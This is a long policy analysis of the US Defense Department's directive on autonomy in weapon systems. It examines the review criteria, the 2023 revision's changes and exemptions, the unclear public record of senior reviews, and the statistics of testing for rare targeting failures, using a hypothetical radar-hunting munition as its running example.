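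Suppose a commander wants to destroy every air defence radar of one model in a 30-kilometre box between midnight and two in the morning, before friendly helicopters cross it. The munition must finish its attacks within that area and time, or else stop attacking or get further input from an operator. Because it may still be in the air with a live warhead at two o'clock, engineers have to decide whether it should then disarm itself, dive into an empty field or fly home. Getting operator input requires a radio link, and an enemy with air defence radars probably has jammers too, so the munition must be able to stop its attack without contacting the operator.

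Keeping the munition inside the box is also hard. At 150 kilometres an hour it could cross the box in 12 minutes, so if it lost satellite navigation near the edge, it might soon be searching for targets outside. A simple radar seeker measures a signal's direction better than its distance, so the munition could lock on to a radar beyond the boundary while still inside and follow the signal out. Its designers would need to convince the reviewers that it locates the radar before it dives, or that it turns back at the boundary.

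Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the bounds can be very wide, because they depend on what the commander and operator intend, and the directive sets no maximum. A commander who deliberately chose a search area 300 kilometres on each side would still have set a limit. A reviewer who objected to a weapon designed for such searches would have a better case under the human judgment criterion, because no commander could know much about everything in 90,000 square kilometres.

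The risk to non-targets is harder to eliminate through engineering. The munition recognises a radar's signal, which gives little information about what is near the antenna. The radar might be next to a block of flats, or it might belong to a neutral country that bought the same model. An enemy could also place a cheap transmitter beside a school to imitate the radar. The reviewers must verify that the "combination of the system's design and concept of employment" accounts for such risks. The Army could fit a camera that checks for the shape of a radar before the final dive. Or it could keep the sensor simple and allow crews to use the munition only where intelligence officers had found no civilians.

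Considering the design and the planned use together is sensible, because the same munition is far more dangerous over a city than over a desert. But it also lets a weapon with a crude sensor pass if the rules for its use are strict, and those rules protect people only if crews follow them under pressure. The directive requires the design to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but only to account for risks to non-targets, in line with what the commander and operator intend. A munition can work as designed and hit the right radar, yet still kill the family next door. The legal review has to cover such harm, because the law of war limits incidental harm to civilians.

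The list for fielding doesn't require reviewers to find separately that the finished munition stays within its limits on time and area, or that its risk to bystanders is acceptable. The general policy on time and area still applies, good tests should expose a munition that strays, and the reviewers must check that crews can use the weapon lawfully. The gap is still strange, because test results on both points exist only after the Army has built the weapon.

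### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed, and the armed forces rarely leave a weapon unchanged for long. A substantially different version needs both approvals again, a rule that Scharre calls "particularly consequential". A single change, such as to the weapon's targets or algorithms, can require new approvals, but only if it puts the new version outside the scope of the earlier approval.

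If the reviewers originally approved the munition for use against air defence radars in general, the Army could probably add a new radar model to its signal library without another approval. If they approved it for only one named model, the same update might need two more approvals. The Army therefore has a reason to request a broad approval at the start, but cautious reviewers have a reason to give a narrow one. The directive does not specify how precisely reviewers must define the scope.

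Some changes are easy to classify. A clearer font on the operator's screen is immaterial, while software that lets the munition attack vehicles as well as radars gives it a new set of targets. Moving the munition from open desert to a busy port is harder to classify. Its code might stay the same, but it would now detect the navigation radars of dozens of civilian ships. The intended operating environment would have changed a great deal, but the rule applies to modified versions and variants, and the Army could argue that it had not modified anything. Either way, commanders must use the weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval.

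The same difficulty arises if the enemy changes its tactics, for example by using decoys that fool an unmodified munition. The directive relies on monitoring to spot the change and on further tests to measure its effect, but it does not clearly require another senior review.

Twenty minor updates in two years might leave the munition with quite different targeting software, even if no single update was substantial. The directive addresses this by comparing the new version with the one that the officials approved, not with the previous one. However, it does not specify who must keep track of the cumulative changes.

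This rule is also in some tension with the requirement for quick reprogramming. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. But the correction might be a substantial change to the algorithms, in which case the improved munition would need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive provides no shorter procedure for safety fixes. The sensible course would be to stop using the munition until the officials had approved the repair, but a wartime commander might prefer to keep using the faulty version or ask for a waiver.

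### What the procedure leaves open

A service must submit its weapon for review before formal development and again before fielding, but the reviewers have no deadline for deciding. One busy office could delay a weapon for months without refusing it. A deadline might make matters worse if officials approved doubtful cases to meet it. The department could instead set a target date and require officials to explain when they miss it.

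The directive also gives reviewers no numerical limit on risk, so they could accept one wrong strike in a thousand from one weapon and reject the same rate in another. It does make the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and Scharre expects this to help answer how safe a weapon must be to win approval. Without thresholds for at least some classes of weapon, a programme manager can't know what test result to aim for. A single number for every weapon would be crude, though, because a mistaken strike by a large missile can do far more harm than one by a small drone.

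The directive does not specify what happens if the three officials disagree. It requires approval from each of them, so one refusal appears to stop the weapon. It does not provide for an appeal or require the dissenting official to give reasons. The Secretary of Defense, as their superior, could presumably settle the matter. In an urgent case, an official who favored approval could also ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver without the others' agreement.

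The department does not have to publish its decisions under the directive, or even disclose that a review took place. Programmes must document a finding that a weapon is exempt, but no rule requires the senior reviewers to record why they approved one. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe the directive as "a document meant for internal bureaucratic consumption", which helps to explain the lack of disclosure requirements. Horowitz, who used to direct the office that receives the review requests, thinks the update that the president ordered in June 2026 could usefully make the directive easier for the public to understand. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a weapon's limits would help an enemy defeat it, but the department could disclose that a review took place without revealing those details.

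Approvals do not expire. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive itself is valid only for a limited period, and the White House has called for a yearly review of it, but neither requires the officials to re-examine a weapon they have already approved. If they approved the munition for fielding in 2024 and nobody modified it, their approval would still be valid in 2044, even if the radars, cities and air traffic around it had changed.

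The directive also has no procedure for withdrawing approval. If the munition began to hit the wrong radars, commanders could stop using it, and the Secretary of Defense could order them to. The Army would have to monitor for changes that called for new tests, and the operational test director sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. But the 2023 text does not require anyone to report bad results to the three reviewers, who might learn of the errors only if someone chose to tell them. The Senate committee's draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. That would make it easier to spot a pattern across several units.

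## What did the 2023 revision change?

Many of the rules described so far date only from January 2023. The 2012 text already had two-stage approval by three senior officials, the same basic definition of an autonomous weapon, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department kept these and rewrote much of the rest. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

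The original directive would have expired on 21 November 2022 unless the Department of Defense reissued, cancelled or certified it within five years. In May 2017 the department issued a version with updated titles and references. It described these changes as administrative, but it also removed the expiry clause. The 2023 revision appeared nine weeks after the original expiry date.

The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the 2023 revision to changes in the department and the world, and to internal rules that require periodic updates. The department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), added advances in technology. Horowitz, who then ran the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the release was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy".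 He also wanted to bring in the AI policies that the department had adopted since 2012, and he hoped to clear up confusion about the policy, as he explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). None of these reasons specifically explains why the department widened the exemptions, although "changes in the world" is broad enough to include a reason for doing so.

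### Approvers and procedure

In 2012 the approvers were the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. All three reviewed a weapon at both stages. The 2023 revision replaced the Chairman with the Vice Chairman. Scharre's line-by-line annotation of the new text mistakenly lists the Vice Chairman among the old approvers, but the 2012 text names the Chairman. The change loosens the review a little by moving military approval down one level, though a Vice Chairman may have more time for each review.

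The department split the old acquisition job in two in 2018, so the revision had to divide that job's role in the review. Research and Engineering now approves weapons before formal development, and Acquisition and Sustainment approves them before fielding. Each stage still requires three signatures, but a weapon now needs approval from four offices over its life instead of three, which makes the review slightly stricter.

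Under the 2012 text, the services had to submit their weapons to all three approvers, but requests now go only to the office of the Under Secretary for Policy. The revision also added a working group, a flow chart and a rule that programmes must record why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares the record to a box that officials must tick, which forces them to ask whether a weapon needs review. This rule tightens the procedure, while the other additions mainly clarify it. The department also reworded the waiver for urgent cases.

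### Wider exemptions and a missing safeguard

The revision loosens the review most through its exemptions. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms", so a weapon guarding a ship had to be on the ship. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere else. Scharre points out that people beside a malfunctioning weapon can shut it down by hand, but the exemption no longer requires anyone to be there.

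To be exempt from senior review, a weapon must still let its operators stop an engagement after a failure, including one caused by jamming or degraded communications. This wording is less permissive than Breaking Defense's report that a weapon with nobody on site could still fire if the network went down. A launcher that kept firing after losing its only link would arguably need senior approval. But the department does not spell this out, and a military service might argue that a backup link was enough.

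The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new. Scharre notes that under the old text, the department would have needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air and missile defence system, on an uncrewed vessel. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no senior official had approved the cannon. The wording mostly supports him, since the department doesn't define "defending" or require an attack to be under way. However, his example omits the requirement that an operator be able to stop the dog from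 firing.

The revision also changed the limit on targets for supervised defensive weapons, which could originally engage anything "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" and may now engage only materiel. Scharre thinks the substance is the same and reads the exemption as allowing attacks on aircraft and vehicles. He is probably right, although neither version makes clear whether firing at a crewed aircraft counts as targeting its crew. The new wording might be slightly narrower, because buildings may not count as materiel, but this hardly matters for a weapon that intercepts incoming attacks.

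In 2023 the Department of Defense removed a 2012 safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as drones that carry missiles. Designers had to ensure that a drone that lost contact with its operator would not select and attack targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already chosen. A drone that did not meet this condition fell outside the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and needed senior approval. Scharre's note on the exemption does not mention the removal.

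The removal makes no difference if the department intends the drone to find its own targets once the link fails, because that would be an autonomous mode. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no such mode. This wording about modes is new and makes the rule clearer and perhaps stricter.

But the removal matters for unintended behaviour. If a drone loses its link on the way to a truck that its operator chose, its software might lock on to a similar truck nearby. The 2012 directive gave designers a specific duty to prevent this. Now they have only general duties to minimise failures and test the weapon in realistic conditions. The rules are therefore looser for armed drones, whose links an enemy has a strong reason to jam.

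The department also added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems. The old text already covered only weapon systems, so this is mostly a clarification, though it makes it harder to argue that targeting software falls under the directive. The department kept the exclusion of cyber weapons because it saw no need to cover them, Horowitz told DefenseScoop.

### Stricter criteria

Most of the changes to the criteria make the review stricter. In a 2022 article for CSIS, Allen counted 11 requirements in the original review, and the 2023 text has 14, seven at each stage. The table compares the main criteria and the design and testing rules behind them.

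| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints | Tightens |
| A weapon that cannot stay within its limits | Stops, or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Stops, or obtains operator input before continuing | Tightens |
| Risk to non-targets | No separate item | The design and planned use must account for it | Tightens |
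| Failures | The design minimises their probability "or" consequences | The design minimises their probability "and" consequences | Tightens |
| AI | No mention | Must be consistent with the department's AI principles and strategy | Tightens |
| Transparency | Feedback on the system's status | Also technology and data sources that relevant staff can explain and audit | Tightens |
| Monitoring after fielding | No separate item | A system must be in place to spot changes in environment, data and use | Tightens |
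| Reprogramming | No item | Tests must show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour | Tightens |
| Modified versions of approved weapons | No explicit rule | Substantially different versions need both approvals again | Tightens |
| Reach of the testing rules | No mention of acquisition routes | Apply whatever the acquisition route | Clarifies and tightens |
| Software tests after a change | A regression test, which checks that the change has not broken existing functions | The best methods available to the department | Loosens |
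| Tests of new operating states | Required for each one | Required as the operational test director decides | Loosens |
| Legal review | "Should ensure" consistency with the law | "Must address" consistency with the law | Clarifies |

The geographic limit closes a gap. If a commander meant a munition to search for targets for two hours, it could have met the 2012 time limit even after drifting 50 kilometres from the battlefield. The change from "seek" to "obtain" is also useful, because the old rule, read literally, allowed a weapon to request guidance, receive no answer because of jamming, and continue the attack. Scharre considers the item on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

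The department gave itself more discretion over testing. Scharre thinks flexible methods make sense when the technology changes quickly. But in 2012 the under secretary for acquisition oversaw the "establishment and enforcement" of testing and safety standards, whereas the equivalent duty of Research and Engineering in the revision mentions only establishing them. The revision does, however, add a requirement that the operational test director approve the operational test plans for major programmes.

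Critics paid more attention to the new phrase "sufficient confidence". Under the 2012 policy, testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. Now these measures need only "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch, crediting Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, notes that the phrase appears six times in the new text and never in the old one.

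The requirement is softer, but less so than that count suggests. Four of the six uses are in passages that create a new duty to monitor weapons for changes that require more tests. The stated purpose in the section on testing is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. Testing could never guarantee this anyway, so the original wording was too strong.

Allen had asked the department for four improvements, and it made two of them, adding a diagram and a clearer definition of an autonomous weapon. He also wanted it to define "AI-enabled" and explain how a weapon's use of machine learning affects the review. The department added the AI criterion but did not define that term. In the CSIS article, Allen also worried that the review could become "insurmountable" if developers had to repeat it every time they retrained a model. He suggested that reviewers approve the retraining process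 and list the new features that would trigger another review. The department instead exempted changes that are not substantial.

### Definitions

The 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but the meaning is the same because the glossary still defines an operator as a person, as it did in 2012. The department also replaced "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch contrasted with the legal obligation that "shall" indicates. An official told campaign groups that the department had only been following its style guide. The central rule has not weakened, because both versions state that weapons outside the exemptions "must be approved".

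The definition of a specific target group matters far more. The 2012 text used the term without defining it, so a service could have argued that every enemy tank of one model in a valley belonged to a group the operator had selected. That would have made the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The new definition rules out this argument, so in practice the review now covers weapons whose sponsors could once have claimed an exemption. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the revision.

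The definitions of formal development and fielding are also new. They clarify when each approval is due, including for prototypes.

The new definition of target selection is less helpful, though the rewording probably changes nothing. Selection used to be the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and is now the "identification" of a target for engagement. Taken literally, the new wording could mean that software selects a tank merely by pointing it out to an operator, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify potential targets if the operator controls the decision to select them.

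The revision changed the definition of an unintended engagement. The term used to mean force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that operators had not intended to target, and it now means force "against" such persons or objects. Human Rights Watch objected, fearing that the new definition would exclude an attack on the intended target that also damaged civilian infrastructure. A department official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition.

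Both have a case. If an air defence missile locks on to an airliner and misses, the 2023 definition counts this as an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition did not, because the missile caused no damage. Harm to bystanders, however, now counts only if it amounts to unacceptable collateral damage. This narrowing is smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests, because both versions expressly include such damage in a part of the definition that the organisation does not quote.

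The organisation also regretted the removal of several references to "control", a word that US diplomats have resisted in international talks on autonomous weapons. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Some of the old references were about hijacking, or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The new text refers in several places to unauthorised parties "interfering" with a weapon, which would also cover jamming. Others mentioned only "loss of control of the system", which could have included a weapon that stopped responding to its own crew. Under the glossary, that would still be a failure, so designers must still guard against it.

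The addition to the definition of failure softens the requirement to minimise failures. The 2012 glossary did not explain what minimising failures meant. The new one allows some risk of unintended engagements for the sake of the mission, and states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". This is sensible up to a point, since any weapon that can fire can hit the wrong thing. But the department does not define how much risk is acceptable, and a service can now cite the definition when a reviewer asks for a safer design that would make the weapon less useful. Human Rights Watch argues that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

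### How people read the revision

Officials played down the revision. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported, and an unnamed official told Garamone that it was "a clarification, not a major change". This is accurate about the core of the policy, but not about the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles or the rule on modified weapons, because both change which weapons need approval. Some early coverage overstated the change. On the day of the release, Breaking Defense wrote that the senior review would "come in the form of" the new working group, but the group only supports the officials who decide.

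Klare saw the revision as encouragement to build autonomous weapons. He told Breaking Defense that the extra procedure might sound daunting but was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know which criteria they had to meet. Scharre said in the same article that the old directive required a review without making clear how to start one.

The text supports the claim that the procedure is easier to follow. It is not obviously easier to pass, because there are three more criteria and a substantially modified weapon has to go through it again. The added clarity could lead to more autonomous weapons if programme managers were holding back because they believed, like Colonel Pelini, that the policy required a human in the loop, since a flow chart could change their minds. It would make little difference if they had no such weapon to propose.

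Human Rights Watch welcomed the geographic limit but concluded that many of the old weaknesses remained. This is largely right, because the department still does not define appropriate human judgment and senior officials can still approve autonomous weapons that target people. But the organisation makes one significant error when it describes the exempt defensive weapons as semi-autonomous. They are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so the directive exempts more autonomy from review than Human Rights Watch implies. The organisation also judges the directive against the treaty it wants, which would ban some autonomous weapons outright. Any policy that relies only on approvals would fall short of that standard.

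Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does nothing to curb proliferation". The revision's paragraph on foreign sales is almost identical to the 2012 version and still leaves those sales to the department's existing export procedures.

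## How often has the review been used?

The public does not know how many weapons have gone through the senior review. The department last gave a number, zero, in March 2019. Since the 2023 revision, officials have declined to say whether the reviewers have examined, approved or rejected any weapons.

People who cite the record often confuse three different claims. In 2019, the department said that none of its weapons had required the review. In November 2022, the Congressional Research Service was still saying that no reviews were known, which described what outsiders had heard. Since 2023, the department's position has been that it does not disclose the number, which could be anything, including zero.

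### The record since 2019

The figure of zero comes from Elissa Smith, a department spokesperson, who said, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Her statement appeared in Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (6 March 2019) as the answer to whether the directive's waiver could mean that secret programmes already included lethal AI. The article was about ATLAS, an Army project to help the crews of ground vehicles find and aim at targets at least three times faster.

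Smith's use of the word "required" does not rule out exempt weapons, which do not have to undergo the review. Breaking Defense suggested in 2023 that her words could also fit a weapon that had received a waiver. The original article makes this less likely, because it presents her statement as a denial that waivers had been used to hide such weapons. A bigger limitation is that Smith could speak only for weapons that the services had recognised as needing review. She would probably not have known if a programme had wrongly classified its missile as semi-autonomous.

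The Congressional Research Service first issued its short primer on US policy on 27 March 2019. Human Rights Watch quotes it as stating that "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior level review process". The primer's reason was that the United States was "not currently known to be developing" lethal autonomous weapons. This inference from a lack of public evidence adds little to Smith's statement. Human Rights Watch presents the sentence as a 2019 finding but cites the version of 14 November 2022. The version of 26 March 2026 no longer includes the sentence and notes only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed such weapons. A citation of the primer for "none known" should therefore give the 2022 date.

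Allen went further in a 2022 piece for CSIS, claiming that no organisation in the department "has even tried" to get a weapon through the review. He used to be a senior AI official at the Pentagon and may well have been in a position to know, but he cites no source.

After it revised the directive, the department stopped saying how many reviews had taken place. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, campaign groups asked an official whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 version. He replied that he could not comment on "individual weapons systems", although a yes-or-no answer would not have identified any.

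Reporters also could not get an answer. Horowitz said in summer 2023 that conversations about different systems were always going on but that he could not discuss any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A spokesperson replied similarly by email in September. When DefenseScoop asked whether this silence was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add about systems that "have gone through or are currently going through" the review.

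The nearest thing to evidence of an actual review is a remark from August 2023, when a senior department expert on autonomy and AI, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said, "We have started that process." The expert was unsure how much more to say because the matter was "not unclassified", but added that the department was putting the new version's rigour into practice. The remark could mean that a weapon had come before the three officials, or only that the working group had begun to advise programmes. It does not show that anyone had approved a weapon.

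In November 2023, the Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, and a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether it was (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

Later sources do not establish how often the review has been used. After leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz explained the review at length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) but gave no count. According to Just Security in July 2026, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known statement from the department denying it. Even a denial would not rule out that officials had approved such a weapon for development, since it might still be years from deployment.

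The department's June 2026 statement to NOTUS about humans in the loop does not settle the question of deployment, because the statement is not true even of Phalanx in automatic mode.

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have named a weapon that went through the review in testimony, budget documents or interviews. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but none of these reports seems to be public.

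### Why might reviews be rare?

Perhaps nobody proposed a weapon that needed a senior review. The reporter who obtained the 2019 statement thought the real barrier was cultural. Over at least eight years, every officer and official he had spoken to about the subject wanted AI to help people rather than replace them, preferably in jobs such as logistics and maintenance. The most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones), were also still experimental in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, and the directive does not require approval for experiments.

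This explanation was strong in 2019 but has become weaker since. By November 2023, Bajak found that scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Horowitz argues that the military increasingly needs them because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. According to Just Security, Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Requests for review have gone to a single office since 2023. If that office's log showed no requests, auditors would still have to check the weapons that had entered formal development to establish that none had needed a review.

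The exemptions explain how the United States can have so many autonomous weapons and so few known reviews. In 2023, Hicks illustrated the department's decades of experience with autonomy by citing the Aegis and Phalanx defences, both of an exempt kind. Some exempt systems are much newer, such as the active protection systems that shoot down missiles and rockets aimed at a tank, which the Army was just starting to field in 2019.

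But the exemptions don't explain why nobody had proposed an offensive weapon that fell outside them, such as a munition that searches a wide area for radars. The wider exemptions of 2023 also can't explain the count of zero from 2019. Programmes must now keep records when they find a weapon exempt. If those records covered dozens of autonomous defences and almost no requests for review had arrived, the exemptions would be the main reason for the low number of reviews.

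### Keeping a person in the design

A programme can also stay out of the review by having an operator select every target. Just Security writes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", and Anduril's Altius drones seem to fit this description.

It is much harder to show that a programme kept a human operator in order to avoid the review. Just Security notes that limits on autonomy often reflect technical weaknesses, such as unexpected interactions with the environment or the risk of hacking. A commander who distrusts a drone's image recognition will want a person to check the target whether or not doing so avoids a review.

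ATLAS shows how easily outsiders can misread such a decision. After the bad publicity, the Army added a paragraph to its request for proposals promising to follow the department's legal and ethical standards, including the directive. The Army changed only the wording of the request, as Breaking Defense pointed out, but a Defense One headline announced that the military was changing the programme. So ATLAS does not show that fear of a review led engineers to put a person back into the design.

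A finding that a weapon is exempt would probably record that an operator selects the targets, but not why the team chose that design. The best evidence of the team's reasons would be earlier planning documents in which engineers compared that design with a version that chose its own targets, and gave the extra approvals as a reason for dropping that version.

### Mistakes and missing submissions

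Services may also have misclassified weapons or failed to submit them for review. Before 2023, a programme manager could have done either by mistake, because the 2012 directive did not define "specific target group" or make clear how to start a review.

The congressional watchdog's findings on the department's AI guidelines, which Eisner reported, are not encouraging. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the same investigation found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. This shows weak oversight in a related area, but it is not evidence that anyone skipped a senior review.

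In the best-documented mistakes, officers such as Colonel Pelini and General Murray believed that the policy required a person in the loop. Officers who believed this would be more likely to leave autonomy out of a weapon than to add it without telling anyone. There is no public case of a US weapon that clearly needed the review and did not get it, though the secrecy around classification would make one hard to spot.

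To find out, an inspector would have to compare each exemption record with the weapon's software, its manuals and how crews use it. The targeting records proposed in the Senate committee's draft bill, which the Arms Control Association describes, would make this easier. If the log showed that a missile had switched from the truck its operator chose to another one, investigators could ask whether the missile had malfunctioned or the programme had misclassified the weapon.

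### Secret approvals

Officials may have approved weapons without telling the public. The department said "none" in 2019 but has refused to repeat it since 2023, which makes people suspect that the answer has changed. The August 2023 remark about classified details adds to the suspicion. The department also has a motive for secrecy. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, said he wanted adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain".

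However, officials' refusal to give a number is limited evidence that reviews have taken place, because they might also refuse if the number were zero. If they refused only when it was above zero, a refusal would reveal that there had been some. A department that expected to review weapons in future would therefore have a reason to stop answering while the number was still zero. The 2023 revision, which made arrangements for handling more cases, would have been an obvious time to do so.

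Signed approvals would show how often the review has been used, and the annual reports to Congress might too. Even if the reports were classified, legislators could learn the total from them. The reports would need to cover approvals for both development and fielding, and count waivers separately, because a weapon that received a waiver could enter service without a review.

These explanations can all be partly true. A lack of proposals and the broad exemptions are probably enough to explain why the count was zero in 2019. The years since 2023 are much harder to judge. The August 2023 remark suggests that the new procedure was handling at least one real case, but we can't reliably estimate how many others have followed or how they ended.

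### Does the review deter risky weapons?

Allen thought the lack of attempts was "perhaps the strongest proof" of the review's rigour. It is difficult to get signatures from the country's top military officer and two under secretaries, so a sensible programme manager might drop a doubtful idea early. If so, the review could prevent dangerous weapons without the officials ever meeting to discuss one.

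The lack of attempts is evidence of deterrence only if somebody wanted to build a covered weapon and gave up because of the review. Allen's own article suggests a different reason for some of the caution. Pelini was held back by a mistaken belief that there was a ban, rather than by the difficulty of getting three signatures.

Horowitz also believes that the policy has discouraged autonomy, but he sees this as a problem. He writes that myths about the directive create barriers "due to fear of bureaucratic constraints, rather than the state of the technology". He calls the review "a simple checklist" of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet, whereas Allen called it "incredibly rigorous". Allen was writing about the 2012 version and Horowitz mainly about the 2023 one, but this can't fully explain their disagreement, because the newer version has more criteria. Horowitz also had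 a reason to make the review sound easy, since he was trying to persuade the services that they had nothing to fear from a policy his office had rewritten.

If Horowitz is right about the checklist, a good design is likely to pass, and a team that gives up may have been put off by a reputation the review does not deserve. If Allen is right, the review may stop some bad ideas, but the paperwork could also lead a maker to abandon a munition that would have spared civilians. Either way, the deterrent effect is useful only if it mainly stops risky proposals, and there is no public evidence on which proposals people have abandoned.

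A count of zero reviews could mean that developers dropped plans for munitions that choose their own targets because they could not show that the munitions were safe, as the review's supporters hope. It could also mean that developers built such munitions, called them semi-autonomous and never submitted them, as its critics fear. An outsider could tell which had happened only by knowing what weapons the developers had built and how those weapons worked.

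A high number would be ambiguous too. Twenty approvals from 20 requests could mean that the officials approve whatever they receive, or that the working group had already sent the weak cases back. Horowitz described the group to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house", so it could have much of its influence before anyone makes a formal request.

The department could make the record far more informative, without naming any weapon, by publishing yearly totals of questions to the working group, requests for review, approvals, refusals, withdrawals, waivers and findings of exemption. Many withdrawals after advice from the group would suggest that the procedure was changing or stopping designs. Hundreds of exemptions and no requests would give auditors a good reason to examine the files.

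## Can the reviewers know how the weapon will behave?

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon rely on what others tell them about its testing. The service that wants the weapon runs the tests, and other offices judge some of the results. Even excellent testers cannot watch enough engagements to rule out a rare mistake, so the reviewers always have to accept some uncertainty about how the weapon will behave.

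### The testing rules

The directive's testing rules, which also cover weapons exempt from senior review, begin with verification and validation. The directive doesn't define these terms, but engineers normally use verification to mean checking that a system meets its specification, and validation to mean checking that it does what its users need. The radar-hunting munition could pass verification because it recognises every signal in its library, yet fail validation because a common civilian radar emits a signal almost identical to one in the library.

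The Department of Defense also requires repeated cyber tests to see whether the weapon would survive an attack on its software. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test is easier to pass if the service sets lower requirements.

In developmental tests, engineers might fly the munition over an instrumented range and check its seeker, navigation and cut-off one at a time. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers would use it on a mock battlefield with jammers, decoys and civilian transmitters. The operational test director judges the results only for weapons that the director's office oversees.

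If the weapon changes after the first round of operational tests, testers must identify any new "operating states". The munition's states might include searching, tracking, diving and aborting. A table called a state transition matrix describes how the software can move between them. Suppose an update lets the munition return to searching after it has aborted a dive. The update adds no new states, but the munition can now make a second attack that nobody tested. The operational test director can order new tests of the whole weapon after a change like this.

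For any other change, the service must at least show that it has not degraded "critical safety features". The directive does not define these features either. A service could count the cut-off as a critical safety feature but not the seeker's accuracy. An update could then make the munition slightly more likely to choose the wrong radar without failing a required test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

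None of these rules specifies how many trials to run. Suppose the Army flies the munition 300 times over a range full of military and civilian transmitters, and it never attacks the wrong one.

If the munition makes a mistake with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n flights without a mistake. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 flights.

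A munition that made a mistake on 2% of flights would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 flights without one. If it made a mistake on 0.5% of flights, the chance would be 22%, so 300 flights without a mistake can't rule out a 0.5% rate with much confidence.

| Flights with no mistake | Failure rates excluded | Expected mistakes in 1,000 wartime flights at the limit | Time needed at 10 flights a day |
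|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 100 | 3 days |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 10 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 1 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 8 years |

The limit is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. From 300 clean flights alone, the reviewers cannot tell whether the munition is almost perfect or will make several wrong strikes in its first thousand uses.

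If the munition attacked the wrong transmitter once in 300 flights, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, and the Army would need roughly 470 flights in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. Engineers would try to fix the fault instead, but that would change the munition, so the earlier flights would be weaker evidence of how it behaves.

The assumption that flights are independent is also generous. Suppose the Army flies 30 of the 300 flights at each of ten sites, and the munition's software always reacts the same way to the transmitters at a given site. The Army has then in effect run only ten trials. The approximation is too rough for n = 10, but the exact formula gives a limit of 26%. A test report that gives the number of flights but not the variety of sites could therefore make a weapon look much safer than the evidence warrants.

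### What simulation adds

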